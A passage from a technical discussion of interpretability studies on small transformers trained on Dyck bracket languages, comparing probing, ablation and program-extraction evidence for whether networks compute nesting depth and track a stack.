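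Blocking attention doesn't show how the head found the right bracket, and the head may well have used depth. Sharma and colleagues also removed 8, 16 or 32 directions identified by the probes from the head's queries and keys, and the share of attention on the stack top fell by 0.778, 0.816 and 0.890 respectively. They accept that these directions take part in the routing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network does not use the probed variables.

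This result is only suggestive evidence about depth. The directions probably came from the probe for distance in the nesting tree, since a depth probe would not supply so many. Sharma and colleagues also report no comparison with random directions in the queries and keys. Removing 8 random directions from the residual stream cut accuracy by an average of 0.485, so a large effect is not surprising by itself.

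An interchange intervention between the two layers would be a better test. Suppose the base input is `([{}`, which has depth 2 and must be closed next by `]`, and the source input is `{[]`, which has depth 1 and must be closed next by `}`. If the network runs Yao's two-layer program and only its depth at the last position is replaced with the source's, layer 2 will look for the most recent opening bracket at depth 1. That is the `(` in the base, so the network should predict `)`, which is correct for neither input. A network that does not use depth to find the stack top should still predict `]`.

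### Thresholds on bracket frequencies

Where the output depends only on depth, a network may still not compute depth as a number. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a transformer trained on Dyck-(1, 4), the balanced strings of one bracket type nested at most four deep, is a good example. The network has one layer, and its program agrees with it on 99 per cent of inputs. An attention head averages evenly over all tokens so far, including a start token, which gives the share of each kind of token. The MLP then applies three rules:

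```
( is legal       if  share of (  −  share of )  <  4 × share of start token
) is legal       if  share of (  >  share of )
end is legal     if  share of (  =  share of )
```

In the prefix `(()`, which has four tokens including the start token, the start token's share is 1/4, the share of `(` is 1/2 and the share of `)` is 1/4. Both brackets are legal next, since 1/4 is less than 1 and 1/2 is more than 1/4. After `((((`, the start token's share is 1/5 and the share of `(` is 4/5. The network correctly rules out a fifth opening bracket because 4/5 is not less than 4/5.

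Multiplying all the shares by the number of tokens turns the three rules into depth < 4, depth > 0 and depth = 0. The textbook program does this multiplication before testing the depth, while the extracted program compares the shares directly.

A linear probe may find the exact depth anyway. Let n be the number of tokens including the start token, s = 1/n the share of the start token, and u = depth/n the difference between the two bracket shares. A softmax probe can give each candidate depth k the score

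```
k u − (k²/2) s  =  (k × depth − k²/2) / n
```

This is a weighted sum of u and s, and it is largest when k equals the depth, whatever the length. A regression probe cannot output the depth at every length, because the depth is u/s and a weighted sum cannot divide.

The decoding results may therefore differ partly because Singh used softmax probes and Sharma and colleagues used regression. If their Dyck networks hold depth as a share, a regression probe would recover it only roughly, and its scale would be wrong on longer strings. On strings longer than those used for training, their probe's R² did fall to −2.20, with a correlation of 0.18. A shift towards greater depths may also have contributed, as they suggest.

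Whether the extracted program computes depth depends on how finely the candidate program's variable distinguishes depths. The network has the information needed to work out the depth and uses it for comparisons with 0 and 4, so a program with a three-valued variable (zero, in between or full) describes it well. A program that computes an exact depth, such as 2, and then tests it includes a step the network doesn't need. Swapping activations before the MLP cannot distinguish the two programs, because they predict the same output for every swap. A probe for exact depth on the MLP's output alone could distinguish them if the thresholds are sharp, because the extracted program does not separate depths 1 to 3 there.

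Huang and colleagues also extracted less tidy programs for maximum depths of 2 and 12. In the depth-2 network, the head gives opening and closing brackets different weights, so the averages are not true frequencies, and the program corrects for this using the current token. In the depth-12 network, one MLP roughly checks the balance and another corrects some of its errors. For example, after a single opening bracket, the first MLP wrongly lowers the score for another opening bracket, and the second raises it by more.

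### Many attention patterns for one language

In an early study of transformers on Dyck languages, *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found attention maps that matched a stack, with heads attending to the bracket on top. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(2, 4) and found that few of the attention patterns looked like a stack. The patterns also changed with the random starting weights, although every model predicted at least 97 per cent of closing brackets correctly.

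To measure this, Wen and colleagues compared the patterns that 40 differently initialised networks produced for the same prefix. The average squared difference between two patterns was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 between random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer's output to encode only each bracket's type and depth.

They also proved that a two-layer network with even attention can generate Dyck strings of any length, and they confirmed that networks with even attention reach over 99 per cent accuracy. The network can do this if matched brackets cancel. Suppose the first layer gives every bracket a vector for its type and depth, and each closing bracket contributes the opposite of its partner. For `([{}`, the contributions of `{` and `}` add to zero, leaving the vectors for `(` at depth 1 and `[` at depth 2. The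 MLP can take the deepest remaining vector, `[`, and predict `]`. This network depends on depth, but its attention pattern does not show the stack.

Blocking attention to the stack top would also ruin this network, because the bracket's type reaches the last position along that connection. Blocking a random connection would distinguish it from the networks of Sharma and colleagues. With even attention, this would often remove one bracket of a matched pair and leave its partner uncancelled, so it should do considerable damage. In Sharma's networks, the damage was only 0.014, which is good evidence that they rely on a single connection.

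The size of the task may explain why Sharma's networks learned such concentrated attention and Wen's mostly did not. A network that cancels brackets by summing their vectors needs a distinguishable vector for every combination of type and depth. The 8 combinations in Dyck-(2, 4) fit easily into Wen's 50-dimensional vectors, but Dyck-(20, 10) has 200 combinations and Sharma's networks had at most 64 dimensions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

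Even Sharma's networks did not all learn the same solution. One network, trained from a different random starting point, reached similar long-distance accuracy with its specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. A first-layer head cannot reliably find the stack top, by depth or any other means, because its scores depend only on the tokens and positions of the two brackets involved, not on what lies between them. For example, the prefixes `([(())` and `([](()` both have `[` at position 2, `(` at position 4 and `)` at position 6. The stack top is the `[` at position 2 in the first prefix and the `(` at position 4 in the second. The last position would therefore have to score the `[` higher than the `(` in the first prefix and lower in the second, but the scores are the same in both. That network must therefore divide the work between its layers in some other way, and a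 successful depth probe would not show how.
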